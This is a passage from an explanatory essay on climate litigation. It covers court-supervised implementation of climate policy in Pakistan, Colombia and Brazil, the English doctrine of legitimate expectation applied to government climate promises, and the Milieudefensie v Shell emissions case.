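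This makes the forecast the weak point of this route. The 2023 German programme was easy to attack because the government's own figures showed the gap. A government can close the projected gap by adopting more optimistic figures, without changing any policy. German judges can reject a forecast if its method is unsound, its assumptions are unrealistic or its reasoning does not make sense, and the 2024 British ruling shows that a court can question an assumption that policies will be delivered perfectly. But under the January judgment, claimants must bring a new suit to test a new forecast, because it cannot be tested in enforcement proceedings. The appeal in the last suit took twenty months. At that pace, a claimant could win another judgment on the 2030 target with very little time left to act on it, and once 2030 has passed, additional measures for that year would be pointless.

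Parliament's power to change the target is the other limit. Germany's 2024 amendment came in the middle of a case, and the association lost the benefit of its win on the sector limits. A similar change may be coming in Baden-Württemberg. UA.News' *Court orders Baden-Württemberg to step up climate action*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that the state's coalition has agreed to replace its fixed targets for transport, energy and buildings with a looser "sectoral responsibility". In Britain, the Conservative leader promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, which a future parliament could do by ordinary legislation.

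Some countries make such a retreat harder. The German parliament would have to justify a weaker long-term goal under the constitution, and EU members have European targets that a national parliament cannot repeal. Even without such limits, a government that wants to escape its target has to propose the change openly and win a majority for it, rather than keep the target in law and plan to miss it.

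## Ordering neglected policies to be carried out: Pakistan, Colombia and Brazil

The Irish judges did not decide what a court can do about a climate plan that no statute requires. The Lahore High Court had already faced that question in 2015, when it held that Pakistan's government had violated constitutional rights by failing to carry out its own climate policy. Supreme courts in Colombia and Brazil later ordered their governments to act on a deforestation pledge, a climate fund and a plan to protect the Amazon rainforest.

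As with a statutory target, the government has already written down what it should do, and the claimant mainly has to show that officials have done little to carry it out. But a government is normally free to drop a policy that is not law, so the judge also has to find a right that the neglect violates.

### Pakistan: a case that stayed open for over two years

Pakistan adopted a National Climate Change Policy in 2012 and then a framework for carrying it out between 2014 and 2030. The framework listed more than 700 actions and sorted them by deadline, with the priority actions due within two years. Most concerned adaptation, since Pakistan emits little but suffers badly from floods and droughts. Asghar Leghari, a farmer, sued because he saw no practical progress. He feared losing his livelihood if the government did nothing to conserve water or introduce heat-resistant crops.

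In *Ashgar Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan* (2015), Judge Syed Mansoor Ali Shah of the Lahore High Court summoned some twenty ministries and departments. A senior climate ministry official told him that 232 priority actions had to be finished by 2016, and admitted that other departments had mostly not responded well to his reminders. Shah held that the state's "delay and lethargy" in implementing the framework violated citizens' fundamental rights. He relied mainly on the rights to life and dignity, and read the right to life as including a healthy environment. The framework was not a statute, but it let him judge the government's conduct against its own words.

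Shah then treated the case as a "continuing mandamus", an order that a court keeps supervising after issuing it. Each department had to name a person responsible for climate policy and list the priority actions it could finish by the end of 2015. To monitor this work, he set up a 21-member Climate Change Commission led by Parvez Hassan, an environmental lawyer. It included senior civil servants, environmental groups and Leghari's lawyer, and every ministry had to assist it. Pakistani judges had used such commissions before. *Resolving Environmental Disputes in Pakistan* documents a Lahore Clean Air Commission that the same court appointed in 2003.

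The case took 28 hearings. On 25 January 2018, in the Lahore High Court's *Asghar Leghari Versus Federation of Pakistan* (2018), Shah wrote that the commission's efforts had led to almost 66.11 percent of the priority actions being completed. The commission itself had claimed less, reporting that its working groups had "addressed" 160 of 242 priority actions, that progress was uneven, and that many actions needed more time and money. Nobody had requested or submitted a completion report for any of the actions.

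Even the number 160 is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same report the commission counted progress on 144 actions, about 60 percent, and said it had added none since its previous report. Much of the work was also preparatory. When the commission sorted the actions by type, fewer than a quarter involved infrastructure or technology, and the rest were things like research, training and drafting policy.

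Shah dissolved the commission at Hassan's suggestion and left further implementation to the federal and provincial governments, which by then had a new climate change act to carry out. He replaced the commission with a six-member standing committee and did not formally dispose of the case, so the committee could ask the court to revive it. He joined Pakistan's Supreme Court the following month.

International IDEA's *Leghari v Federation of Pakistan (Lahore High Court, 2015)* rates the ruling as implemented. That rating is fair for the orders themselves, which required departments to appoint people, make lists and cooperate. International IDEA also credits the commission with first drafting the National Water Policy of April 2018 and the Punjab Water Act of 2019. The credit for the national policy is questionable, because the framework that Leghari sued over already called for approving a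 draft national water policy. The commission more plausibly had influence in Punjab, where it reported developing a draft provincial policy. There is little public evidence that the standing committee has done much since 2018.

### Colombia: plans within months, and a missed target

At the Paris climate summit in 2015, Colombia's government pledged to reduce net deforestation in the Colombian Amazon to zero by 2020. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties and court decisions, the target also came from the country's National Development Plan for 2014–2018. But in 2016 Colombia lost over 178,000 hectares of forest, 44 percent more than the year before, including about 70,000 hectares in the Amazon.

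Twenty-five children and young people aged 7 to 25 sued using the *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. A lower court rejected their claim because the problem was collective, but they won on appeal on 5 April 2018.

In *STC4360-2018* (2018), the Supreme Court of Colombia reasoned that people cannot enjoy life, health or dignity without a healthy environment, so a *tutela* can cover environmental harm that affects the claimants' own rights. It used official forecasts that Colombia would warm by 1.6°C by 2041, when the claimants would be adults, and by 2.14°C by 2071, when they would be elderly. The court held that the state had failed to deal with deforestation despite its international commitments and its own laws, and cited the 2020 pledge as one of the neglected obligations. It also recognised the Colombian Amazon as a "subject of rights", as the Constitutional Court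 had earlier done for the Atrato river.

The orders had short deadlines. The presidency and two ministries had four months to write an action plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" for the Amazon, and they had to involve the claimants and affected communities in both. Every municipality in the region had five months to update its land-use plan, and three regional environmental agencies had the same time to produce their own plans. All the defendants had to step up their existing efforts within 48 hours.

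By July 2018 the environment ministry had held five workshops in Amazon municipalities, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. The deadlines for the national plans passed around the time a new president, Iván Duque, took office that August. A year after the ruling, Dejusticia, which had represented the claimants, complained that the government had not complied.

Colombia missed the target by a wide margin. IDEAM, the state institute that monitors the forests, recorded about 109,000 hectares of deforestation in the Colombian Amazon in 2020, well above the 2016 figure that had prompted the lawsuit. Deforestation fell to about 44,000 hectares in 2023, Gustavo Petro's first full year as president, then rose to about 77,000 in 2024, also under Petro.

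The Supreme Court of Colombia had itself explained why a plan might achieve little. The claimants attributed 60 to 65 percent of the clearing to land grabbing and most of the rest to illegal crops and mining. The judges told the state to fill the void that the FARC guerrillas had left in the region after the 2016 peace agreement. Gaining control of remote territory takes ministries longer than the four months in which they can write a plan. Armed groups also directly affect how much forest is cleared. Observers linked the fall in clearing in 2023 partly to a ban imposed by a dissident FARC faction, and the later rise partly to the faction lifting it.

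One of the claimants' lawyers, writing for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, admitted that human rights lawyers focus more on winning judgments than on following them up. Bookman and colleagues warn that rulings governments ignore can disillusion people with democracy. The Colombian case carries that risk because the claimants were so young and the promises so large.

A later Colombian order was much narrower. In April 2023 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, gave the environment ministry six months to comply with its duties under a 2018 climate law (Climate Litigation Database, *Office of the Inspector General and Others v. Ministry of Environment*). An official watchdog brought the case, and the judges could rely on the duties in the statute.

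### Brazil: the fund that the government would not spend

Brazil's National Climate Change Fund has a firmer legal basis than the Pakistani framework because parliament created it by statute in 2009. In 2019, the first year of Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, the environment ministry prepared no annual spending plan, the fund's steering committee did not meet, and the money went unused. Four political parties sued in June 2020.

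The fund had also performed poorly before Bolsonaro. *Human Rights and Climate Change for Climate Litigation in Brazil and Beyond* (Tigre and Setzer, 2024) reports that only 13 percent of the R$4.36 billion it received between 2010 and 2022 went to specific projects. In four earlier years it transferred nothing to the national development bank, which handles most of its spending. But in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 708* (2022), the Supremo Tribunal Federal, Brazil's highest court, found from the documents from 2019 and 2020 that the government had deliberately held the money back until it could change the committee's membership and control its decisions.

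Brazil's government argued that only the executive could manage public funds, according to ESCR-Net's *PSB et al v. Brazil (on Climate Fund) (ADPF 708)*. Ten of the eleven judges disagreed. Parliament had decided what the money was for, so a government that refused to spend it was overriding parliament. The separation of powers, usually the defendant's best argument in a climate case, therefore supported the claimants. The judges also relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and on Brazil's international commitments.

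They ordered the government to keep the fund running and allocate its money every year, and banned it from freezing the fund's revenue. The order did not set a required size for the fund, so a government and parliament that wanted less climate spending could still put less money into it.

The ruling is best known for treating the Paris Agreement as a human rights treaty. In Brazil such treaties have "supralegal" rank, above ordinary statutes. According to the Climate Litigation Database, courts may now invalidate any Brazilian law that contradicts the agreement or the country's pledge under it. This could matter a great deal in later cases, particularly if parliament weakens a climate law. It mattered less here because the claimants could already rely on a statute and a constitutional right. A judge striking down a law for contradicting the agreement would also face the familiar problem that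 the agreement sets no figure for Brazil.

The government had released much of the climate fund's money before the judgment. The Supremo Tribunal Federal found that the government had hurriedly restarted the fund once the parties sued. The government released all the money for loans but only part of the money for grants, and that part went to a waste project in the state of Rondônia. This was a strange priority for a climate fund, since waste produces about 4 percent of Brazil's gross emissions. In 2021 the court had refused to suspend the payment because the complaint was too general. A court order can make a government release funds, but it does little to ensure that the government spends them well.

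Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced Bolsonaro in January 2023, and in 2024 his government added about R$10 billion to the fund from green bond sales, more than twice what the fund had received in its first thirteen years. The judgment did not require this increase, but it gave the larger fund legal protection against a future president who tried to freeze it.

### Brazil: the plan to stop Amazon deforestation

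The other Brazilian case concerned a plan to prevent and control deforestation in the Amazon. LatestLaws describes the plan as a package of measures and financial directives that the federal government agreed in 2004. Annual clearing fell from almost 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to under 5,000 in 2012, according to INPE, Brazil's space research institute. The Bolsonaro government abandoned the plan in 2019, and clearing reached about 13,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2021.

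The claimants, again political parties, asked the court to make the government carry out the plan. The judges began hearing the case in spring 2022 as part of a "green package" of environmental suits described in *O Direito Ambiental no Supremo Tribunal Federal (2023)*. One judge then asked for more time, and the court did not decide the case until March 2024. By then Lula had been in office for over a year and had revived the plan.

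The majority therefore declined to declare an "unconstitutional state of affairs", a finding that the state has failed so widely that ordinary remedies are not enough. It held that the government was already repairing the damage, but ordered it to continue. The government must strengthen the environmental agencies, report on its progress, and reduce annual clearing to 3,925 square kilometres by 2027 and to zero by 2030. The 2027 figure was another self-set commitment. An earlier government had adopted it by decree as the goal for 2020, 80 percent below the 1996–2005 average, but missed it.

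Clearing roughly halved between the year to July 2021 and the year to July 2024. Nearly all of that fall came before the judgment, so the order cannot have caused it. The lawsuit may have put some pressure on the government earlier, but clearing still exceeded 11,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2022, when the case had been pending for over a year. The change of government is a far better explanation. The earlier fall from 2004 to 2012 supports it, because the plan worked then without a court order. In the year to July 2025 clearing was about 5,800 square kilometres, so it must drop by another third to meet the 2027 target.

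### Which remedies produced results

Ordering the release of money was the easiest of these remedies to enforce. The government controlled the money, anyone could check whether it had been paid out, and the defendants gave up much of their position before the court ruled. Ordering new plans worked worst, because Colombia's government could miss the deadlines without immediate consequence, and a finished plan would still have depended on people outside the government's control.

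The Pakistani commission is harder to judge. It probably sped up the work, since officials who had ignored the climate ministry's reminders now had to report to a judge. A change of government cannot explain the activity, because the same party governed Pakistan and Punjab the whole time the commission existed. But the evidence of progress comes mostly from the commission itself, which included the responsible officials and so had some reason to describe their work generously. Supervision also relied on Shah's personal commitment. It could have continued after he closed the case, but there is little sign that it did.

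Brazil's two rulings are more useful as protection against a future government than as an explanation of what Lula's government has done. The strength of that protection will become clear only when a president who opposes these policies has to decide whether to obey the rulings.

### What the constitutions made possible

As in South Korea, judges in all three countries could connect environmental neglect directly to a constitutional right. Brazil's constitution expressly protects a healthy environment. Pakistan's did not at the time, but its judges had derived that protection from the right to life since the 1990s. Colombian judges call their 1991 constitution an "Ecological Constitution" because it contains so many environmental provisions.

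Access to court was just as important. Pakistani courts accept public interest petitions from citizens and can question officials directly instead of relying on what the parties submit. In Colombia, anyone, including a child, can file a *tutela*. In Brazil, a political party with a seat in Congress can take a constitutional complaint straight to the highest court, so the opposition could sue over the fund without finding an individual victim.

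Colombia's procedure is less suited to such a case. The Supreme Court of Colombia said that a *tutela* order must aim to restore individual rights, not collective ones, but it then ordered land-use plans for an entire region and gave rights to a forest. One defence is that nobody can protect the climate for the claimants without protecting it for everyone else. But the same reasoning would let almost any citizen challenge almost any environmental failure.

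These constitutions only partly protect against a government withdrawing its policy. In Brazil the judges said that courts must prevent environmental protection from going backwards, so repealing the fund or the deforestation plan would be open to another legal challenge. Leghari's case had no such safeguard. If Pakistan had cancelled its framework, he could still have invoked his right to life, but the court would no longer have had the list of 242 actions it used to judge the government's performance.

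## Whether a government promise binds by itself: legitimate expectations

The Pakistani, Colombian and Brazilian claimants could each invoke a constitutional right that the neglected policy was supposed to protect. A claimant with no such right and no statute must rely on the promise itself. English law sometimes enforces such a promise through the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a clear official promise or settled practice can limit a public authority's freedom to depart from it.

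The doctrine of legitimate expectations can protect a procedure or a substantive benefit. If a council promises to consult residents before closing a care home, a court that enforces the promise makes the council consult, but the council may still close the home afterwards. If the council promises to keep the home open, a court that enforces the promise decides the outcome. Some promises are hard to classify, and Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane* (2019) notes that the doctrine spans procedure and substance awkwardly.

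### The English test

In the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019), Lord Kerr drew the test for a legitimate expectation from three decades of case law. The claimant must first prove a promise that was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". A conditional promise can pass this test once its condition is met. Ministers had promised Mrs Finucane a public inquiry only if a judge recommended one, and the promise became unqualified when he did. But following a policy for years does not amount to a promise to keep it. In a 2008 case that Kerr quoted, Lord Justice Sedley said that people who benefit from a policy can expect fair treatment under it and no change that unfairly defeats their reliance on it, but they cannot expect the policy to stay the same.

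The claimant must also be entitled to enforce the promise. People who gave something up because of the promise have a better case. Kerr did not have to decide whether this was necessary, but he would not have required it, because authorities could then drop their promises "at whim" whenever nobody had suffered a tangible loss. Judges have also disagreed about promises made to everybody. According to the High Court's *Wheeler, R (on the application of) v Office of the Prime Minister* (2008), Lord Keith said in 1995 that the doctrine could not reasonably extend to the public at large, whereas Sedley later saw no difficulty in holding a government to its promises about powers that affect everyone. The *Wheeler* judges treated the fact that a promise was made to the public as relevant but not decisive.

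The authority then has to justify breaking the promise. How closely the court examines its reasons depends on the type of case, and the Court of Appeal distinguished three types in *Coughlan* (1999):

- Sometimes the authority only has to bear its earlier promise in mind, and the court intervenes only if the new decision is irrational.
- If the authority promised a procedure, such as consultation, the court insists on it unless there is an overriding reason, and the court judges that reason for itself.
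- If the authority promised a substantive benefit, the court weighs the unfairness of withdrawing it against the public interest in the change, and may forbid the change as an abuse of power.

Lord Justice Laws later said that the first and third types are not "hermetically sealed". In his view, a promise is harder to break if the authority made it unambiguously to a specific group who then relied on it. It is easier to break if the decision lies in the "macro-political field", meaning broad policy that affects large parts of the public, including people who are not before the court. Few subjects are more macro-political than climate policy, so this last factor matters most for climate promises.

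### A home for eight people

A road accident left Ms Coughlan severely disabled. When her health authority in Devon wanted to close the hospital where she lived, it moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House and promised them it would be their "home for life", according to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*. The authority later decided to close Mardon House too, but it lost in court because it had not shown that any public interest outweighed such a clear promise.

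Coughlan is the leading English case on substantive expectations, and its facts were unusually favourable to the claimant. The authority had made its promise to eight identifiable people, who had moved house because of it. The judges could see roughly what keeping the promise would involve, and they could enforce it without redesigning health policy. The court also held that removing Ms Coughlan from her home in breach of the promise was incompatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as Legal Action Group notes in a second summary. The promise was a separate ground for the decision, but even this case, the strongest precedent for enforcing a promise, also involved a human right.

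### Nuclear power: a consultation that ministers had to repeat

In a 2003 energy white paper, the British government said it would not support new nuclear power stations for the time being. It also promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing that position (quoted in Thornton and Edwards, *Power hungry*). In July 2006, after a consultation on energy policy in general, ministers announced that they now supported new nuclear power stations, and Greenpeace sued.

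The High Court found in February 2007 that the government had frustrated Greenpeace's legitimate expectation. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), published by the chambers of one of Greenpeace's barristers, lists the consultation's defects. The consultation document read like a list of issues for discussion and contained no proposal. It gave people too little information to respond intelligently, and it misled them about the work of the official committee on radioactive waste, whose draft report came out two weeks after the consultation closed. Mr Justice Sullivan said that a court should find a consultation unlawful only if something had gone "clearly and radically wrong", a passage reproduced in *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*.

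Nuclear policy is plainly macro-political, and the promise was made to the whole country. Greenpeace could still win because it did not ask the court to decide whether Britain should build reactors. The remedy was correspondingly limited. Greenpeace had asked the judge to quash the decision, but he only declared it unlawful, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*. The Independent's *PM's nuclear power consultation was a sham, court rules* reported that the minister responsible, Alistair Darling, accepted that he would have to consult again. World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* reported that he still saw a role for nuclear power. In January 2008, after a second consultation, the government again backed new reactors.

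### A referendum and a public inquiry

If ministers must keep a promise to consult the public, it is not obvious why they may break a promise to hold a referendum. Stuart Wheeler made roughly this argument in 2008. Tony Blair had promised a referendum on the European Union's Constitutional Treaty, which French and Dutch voters then rejected. Its successor, the Lisbon Treaty, contained much of the same material, but the government decided to ratify it without a referendum. Wheeler said the promise implicitly covered any treaty with the same effect.

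The High Court rejected the claim because the government had made no clear promise about the Lisbon Treaty, and whether the two treaties were equivalent was a political judgment. A House of Commons committee thought them substantially equivalent, while the Dutch Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, thought them substantially different. The court said it would not have enforced even a clear promise, because a promised referendum lay "so deep in the macro-political field" that courts should stay out. It compared the pledge to a promise to call an early election, which is for voters and Parliament to enforce, not judges.

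Their third reason best explains the difference from Greenpeace. A minister can open a consultation whenever he likes, but a referendum needs legislation. Ministers introduce bills as members of Parliament, and the courts may not control Parliament's proceedings. Wheeler had narrowed his claim to a duty to introduce a bill to meet this objection, but the judges pointed out that ministers could then have voted against it.

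*Finucane* is harder to reconcile with the Greenpeace case, because the government in *Finucane* could have kept its promise without a new law. Loyalist gunmen murdered Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in 1989, and later investigations found that members of the security forces had colluded with loyalists. In 2001 the British government agreed to hold a public inquiry if an international judge recommended one. Peter Cory, a retired Canadian judge, recommended an inquiry in 2004, and ministers repeated the promise to Finucane's widow, Geraldine, over the next four years. A new government chose a review by a lawyer instead, partly because the Prime Minister feared a long and costly inquiry.

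All five justices agreed that Mrs Finucane had a legitimate expectation of an inquiry, but she lost on this ground. Lord Kerr held that if political circumstances change and a government abandons a promise in good faith, on genuine policy grounds, the promise will be difficult to enforce. She had called the government's decision-making a sham, but the justices found no clear evidence of that.

Kerr's reasoning is not entirely consistent. He said that an authority may not depart from a clear promise unless doing so is shown to be fair, and that the court decides what is fair. But in applying the test, he mainly asked whether the government had acted in good faith, which is much easier to satisfy. He also called the promise procedural, the type that courts are supposed to protect most firmly, while the trial judge had called the expectation substantive. Both descriptions make some sense, since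 an inquiry is a procedure but was also what Mrs Finucane wanted.

One possible explanation is that the ministers in *Finucane* openly withdrew their promise and gave reasons, while the ministers in the Greenpeace case claimed to have kept theirs. If so, a government that cancels a promised consultation for a stated policy reason could be in a better position than one that carries it out badly. That would be an odd incentive, so a court might well demand a stronger reason for cancelling a consultation than for cancelling an inquiry.

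Mrs Finucane's claim based on the promise failed, but she won her appeal under the right to life. As Glasson (2019) explains in *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review*, the state had breached its duty under Article 2 of the Convention to investigate the killing properly. The court did not order a public inquiry, though the government announced one in September 2024.

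### The European Union, Canada and Australia

European Union law also protects substantive expectations, but only if an authorised source has given "precise, unconditional and consistent" assurances and a prudent business could not have foreseen the change. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch dairy farmer had accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new rules gave him no production quota because he had sold no milk in the baseline year. The European Court of Justice ruled for him because the authorities had encouraged him to stop. But in *Anie* (2021), the same court held that EU law did not in principle prevent Italy from cutting future subsidy payments to solar power producers, even though they had signed agreements with a public company.

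In Canada the doctrine protects only procedure. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this rule in 1991 to a federal plan to limit contributions to the welfare costs of the richer provinces. British Columbia said it had expected no such change without its consent. The court held that a legitimate expectation can entitle someone to be heard or consulted but cannot give them a veto, and that the doctrine does not restrict a government's freedom to introduce a bill. Under this rule, the promise made to Ms Coughlan could have entitled her to be consulted, but not to stay in her home.

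Australia briefly had the most useful rule for climate claimants, because it allowed a treaty to create a legitimate expectation. In *Teoh* (1995), officials had refused residence to a Malaysian father with a drug conviction. Australia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child but had not made it part of domestic law. The High Court of Australia held that ratification was a positive statement to the world and to the Australian people. Unless the government said otherwise, people could therefore expect officials to treat children's interests as a primary consideration. Officials who intended not to do so had to give the person affected a chance to argue against that decision.

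Although the protection was procedural, ministers responded within weeks with a statement that ratifying a treaty should not create any such expectation. Several members of the High Court criticised *Teoh* in 2003, and in 2015 the court rejected legitimate expectation as a test for whether somebody is owed a fair procedure. Even before this criticism, *Teoh* would have been less useful for the Paris Agreement than for the children's convention, which sets out fairly directly what officials should consider in an individual case.

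### Heathrow and the Paris Agreement

The British courts have been clearer that ratification is not a promise to the public. In June 2018 the transport secretary adopted a national policy statement supporting a third runway at Heathrow. Under the Planning Act 2008, such a statement must explain how it takes account of "Government policy" on climate change. Two campaign groups, Friends of the Earth and Plan B Earth, argued that this included the government's commitment to the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. They cited the government's ratification of the agreement in 2016 and remarks that two ministers, Andrea Leadsom and Amber Rudd, had made in March that year. The Court of Appeal agreed and held that the policy statement had no legal effect. The government accepted the ruling, but the airport's owner appealed.

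The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the airport in December 2020. The case was about the meaning of a statute, so nobody had to prove a legitimate expectation. But the UK Supreme Court's *R (FoE Ltd) v Transport Secretary* (2021) used the first step of the doctrine as the "absolute minimum" that a statement must satisfy to count as government policy. The two ministers' remarks failed this test because they did not mention the temperature goals and left open how the net zero emissions goal would enter British law. The justices wanted to avoid what the court's press summary, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others)* (2020), calls a "bear trap", in which civil servants would have to search parliamentary debates and press releases for anything that might count as a policy.

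By then the campaigners had stopped arguing that ratification alone was enough, but the justices addressed the point anyway. They said that ratification has no effect of its own in domestic law, and that it cannot be free of qualification because nobody yet knows which domestic laws will follow.

Under the ruling, a policy can count even if it is not a statutory target. The justices said that if the government had adopted and published a policy of asking Parliament for a specified new carbon target, the transport secretary could have recorded it in the airport statement. The same is presumably true of other formal written policies. But the Planning Act requires only that such a policy be taken into account, not that the government keep it.

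### Which climate promises could bind

A national emissions target would probably fail as a substantive expectation in England, even if the number is clear. A pledge under the Paris Agreement is addressed mainly to other states, and it affects everybody. A government that weakens it can cite energy prices, jobs or a change of political priorities, and after *Finucane* a court is unlikely to second-guess those reasons if they are genuine. If reaching the target needs new legislation, *Wheeler* is a further obstacle. The abandoned Dutch 30 percent target in *Urgenda* would have faced the same problems if the claim had rested on the promise alone.

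Promises to consult are much easier to enforce. Suppose a government publishes a climate plan and promises to consult the public, with full information, before weakening any target in it. If ministers then announce a weaker target without consulting, a court could declare the decision unlawful or quash it, and ministers would have to start again. They could reach the same result after consulting, but they would have to publish their reasons and evidence, which may help opponents in Parliament or in a later case based on a statute or a right.

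A substantive order is realistic mainly for local promises. If a council persuades thirty households to stay in a coastal village by promising to maintain the sea wall until 2050, and they spend their savings on repairs, their position is close to Ms Coughlan's. The court could require the council to keep its promise unless the council shows a sufficiently strong public interest in breaking it. Cost might be enough, since a sea wall can cost far more than a care home and the council may have to take the money from another village's defences.

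Any authority can avoid most of this by wording its promises more carefully. If the council promises to maintain the wall "subject to funding and future review", the promise is qualified and the households will probably lose at the first step.

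## Companies, climate targets and net-zero pledges

Legitimate expectation applies only to public authorities, so nobody can use it to hold a company to its climate target. Many large companies have promised to reach net zero, meaning that they will remove or offset as much as they still emit. Campaigners who think a company is doing too little can argue that it has a duty to cut its emissions, whatever it has promised, or that it has misled people about its promise.

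Claimants have had much more success challenging companies' misleading climate claims than their emissions. Setzer and Higham found that claimants had won more than 65 percent of the decided cases about misleading claims. They also counted at least 25 cases since 2015 in which claimants sought to change how a company operates, and at least 43 in which they sought damages for a company's contribution to climate change. As of June 2026, no case in these last two groups had produced a lasting order to cut emissions or pay compensation.

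### Shell and the 45 percent order

In May 2021 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, came close to changing that. The Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. According to the law firm Freshfields, the order covered scopes 1 to 3, the standard categories for corporate emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own installations, and scope 2 emissions come from the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, which for Shell come mostly from customers burning oil and gas. Milieudefensie put scopes 1 and 2 at only 5 percent of Shell's total. The court required Shell to achieve the reduction in its own operations, but only to make its best efforts with suppliers and customers.

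The court based its ruling on the unwritten duty of care in the Dutch Civil Code, which it had also used against the State in *Urgenda*. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but the judges used them to work out what Dutch society may expect of a company. They also relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding code under which companies should respect human rights wherever they operate.

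The 45 percent figure came from the IPCC's 2018 report. In scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by roughly 45 percent between 2010 and 2030, and the middle half of the scenarios range from 40 to 60 percent. The judges applied this global figure to one company, Shell, and measured the cut from 2019 rather than 2010. Columbia Law School's *Milieudefensie v Shell* (2024) explains that Milieudefensie presented 45 percent as Shell's minimum fair share of the global carbon budget, with 35 or 25 percent as fallback claims.

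### A duty without a percentage

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order on 12 November 2024 but agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. It reasoned that a company's duty depends on how serious the danger is, how much the company has contributed to it and how much it can do about it. The judges expected more of Shell than of most companies because it has been a major fossil fuel seller for over a century.

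Shell argued that only legislators should decide who must cut emissions. The appeal judges replied that complying with existing climate law is not necessarily enough, because neither Dutch nor European legislators had said it was. But EU law set no fixed percentage by which individual companies must cut emissions, so the judges looked for one in climate science.

Shell had set itself a target of cutting its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 50 percent between 2016 and 2030. That is equivalent to a 48 percent cut from 2019, which is more than Milieudefensie wanted. By the end of 2023 Shell had cut these emissions by 31 percent. Milieudefensie pointed out that Shell had weakened targets before, but the court saw no sufficient sign that it would miss this one. The pledge worked as a defence because Shell had a concrete plan and was already carrying it out.

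The dispute over scope 3 was much harder. The appeal judges accepted the 45 percent figure as a global average but would not apply it to Shell. Some sectors can cut emissions faster than others, and Shell's customers are not a cross-section of the world economy. Shell also sells no coal, so if it supplies gas to a factory that used to burn coal, its scope 3 emissions rise even though the world's emissions may fall.

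The court then considered whether a standard existed for oil and gas alone. The parties offered many figures for the cuts needed by 2030, including those of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy scenarios.

| Source | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| IEA net zero scenario, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| The same scenario, updated in 2023 | 28% | 23% |
| UNEP's 2021 report on fossil fuel production, as Milieudefensie calculated it | 36% | 28% |
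| Expert figures, as Milieudefensie recalculated them from 2019 | 28.5–51.7% | 30.1–50.5% |
| Expected effect of the EU's 2030 climate laws, according to Shell | 12% | 18% |

These figures are not fully comparable, because some measure production and others measure emissions from burning fuel. The court found them too varied and unstable to support an order against one company. Milieudefensie invoked the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a danger does not justify inaction. The judges answered that the danger was not in doubt but the legal standard was uncertain, and they would not resolve that uncertainty against a private company.

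In *Urgenda*, the Dutch courts had dealt with a wide range by ordering the lowest figure in it. The appeal court did not separately ask whether 25 percent might be a safe minimum for Shell, although all of Milieudefensie's recalculated figures are higher. That minimum may not have been safe, because Shell disputed the recalculation and the IEA's figures for gas are below 25 percent. Governments had repeatedly endorsed the *Urgenda* range for developed countries, but nobody had endorsed one for oil companies. Even an agreed figure for the whole industry would not settle what one supplier must do if its gas replaces someone else's coal.

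### Would another company sell the oil instead?

The appeal judges' second reason for refusing the scope 3 order was the market-substitution argument. If Shell sells less oil and gas, another company may sell more, and total emissions may stay the same. Dutch law requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in the order it requests, and a claimant would lack that interest if the order would not reduce emissions.

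About a third of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced itself, and the rest came from fuel it bought and resold. If these emissions totaled 100 units, Shell could cut them by 45 percent by reducing its resale emissions from 67 units to 22, without closing any wells. The original producers would still pump the oil, and other traders would deliver it.

Shell's economic expert supported this with the example of Enron's 2001 bankruptcy. He found that the collapse of this large energy trader had disturbed the oil market for only a few months before others took over its business. Milieudefensie replied that Shell is much harder to replace, since it owns tankers, refineries and storage terminals and also finances independent producers. Milieudefensie's reply did not persuade the court, because Shell could continue all of these activities while selling less fuel.

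Milieudefensie's experts also cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit the country did not produce. Other producers would therefore replace much of the lost supply, but not all of it. The judges thought this research had little bearing on Shell, because limiting production across a large country is different from limiting one company's sales.

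The argument that competitors would take over Shell's sales is convincing for the fuel it resells but much weaker for the fuel it produces, which competitors cannot replace so easily. The argument succeeded partly because the 2021 order let Shell choose how to comply. The same freedom had helped the *Urgenda* order survive, but a state that can choose its means still has to cut emissions on its own territory, while a trading company can comply by passing its customers to a competitor.

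Freshfields attributes Shell's victory largely to Milieudefensie's narrow focus on a percentage. The appeal judges said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields "may be at odds" with its duty, but nobody had asked them to rule on those investments. In April 2026, Milieudefensie filed a second lawsuit to make Shell stop developing new fields and cut its emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050.

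A ban on new fields would limit production directly, and a judge could grant it without choosing a percentage. Milieudefensie can cite the IEA's finding that its net zero scenario needs no new fields, although the IEA calls that scenario "a path, not the path" to net zero. But the ban would interfere more with Shell's business decisions. The stepwise cuts will raise the same dispute over numbers as before.

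### The Dutch Supreme Court and a German refusal

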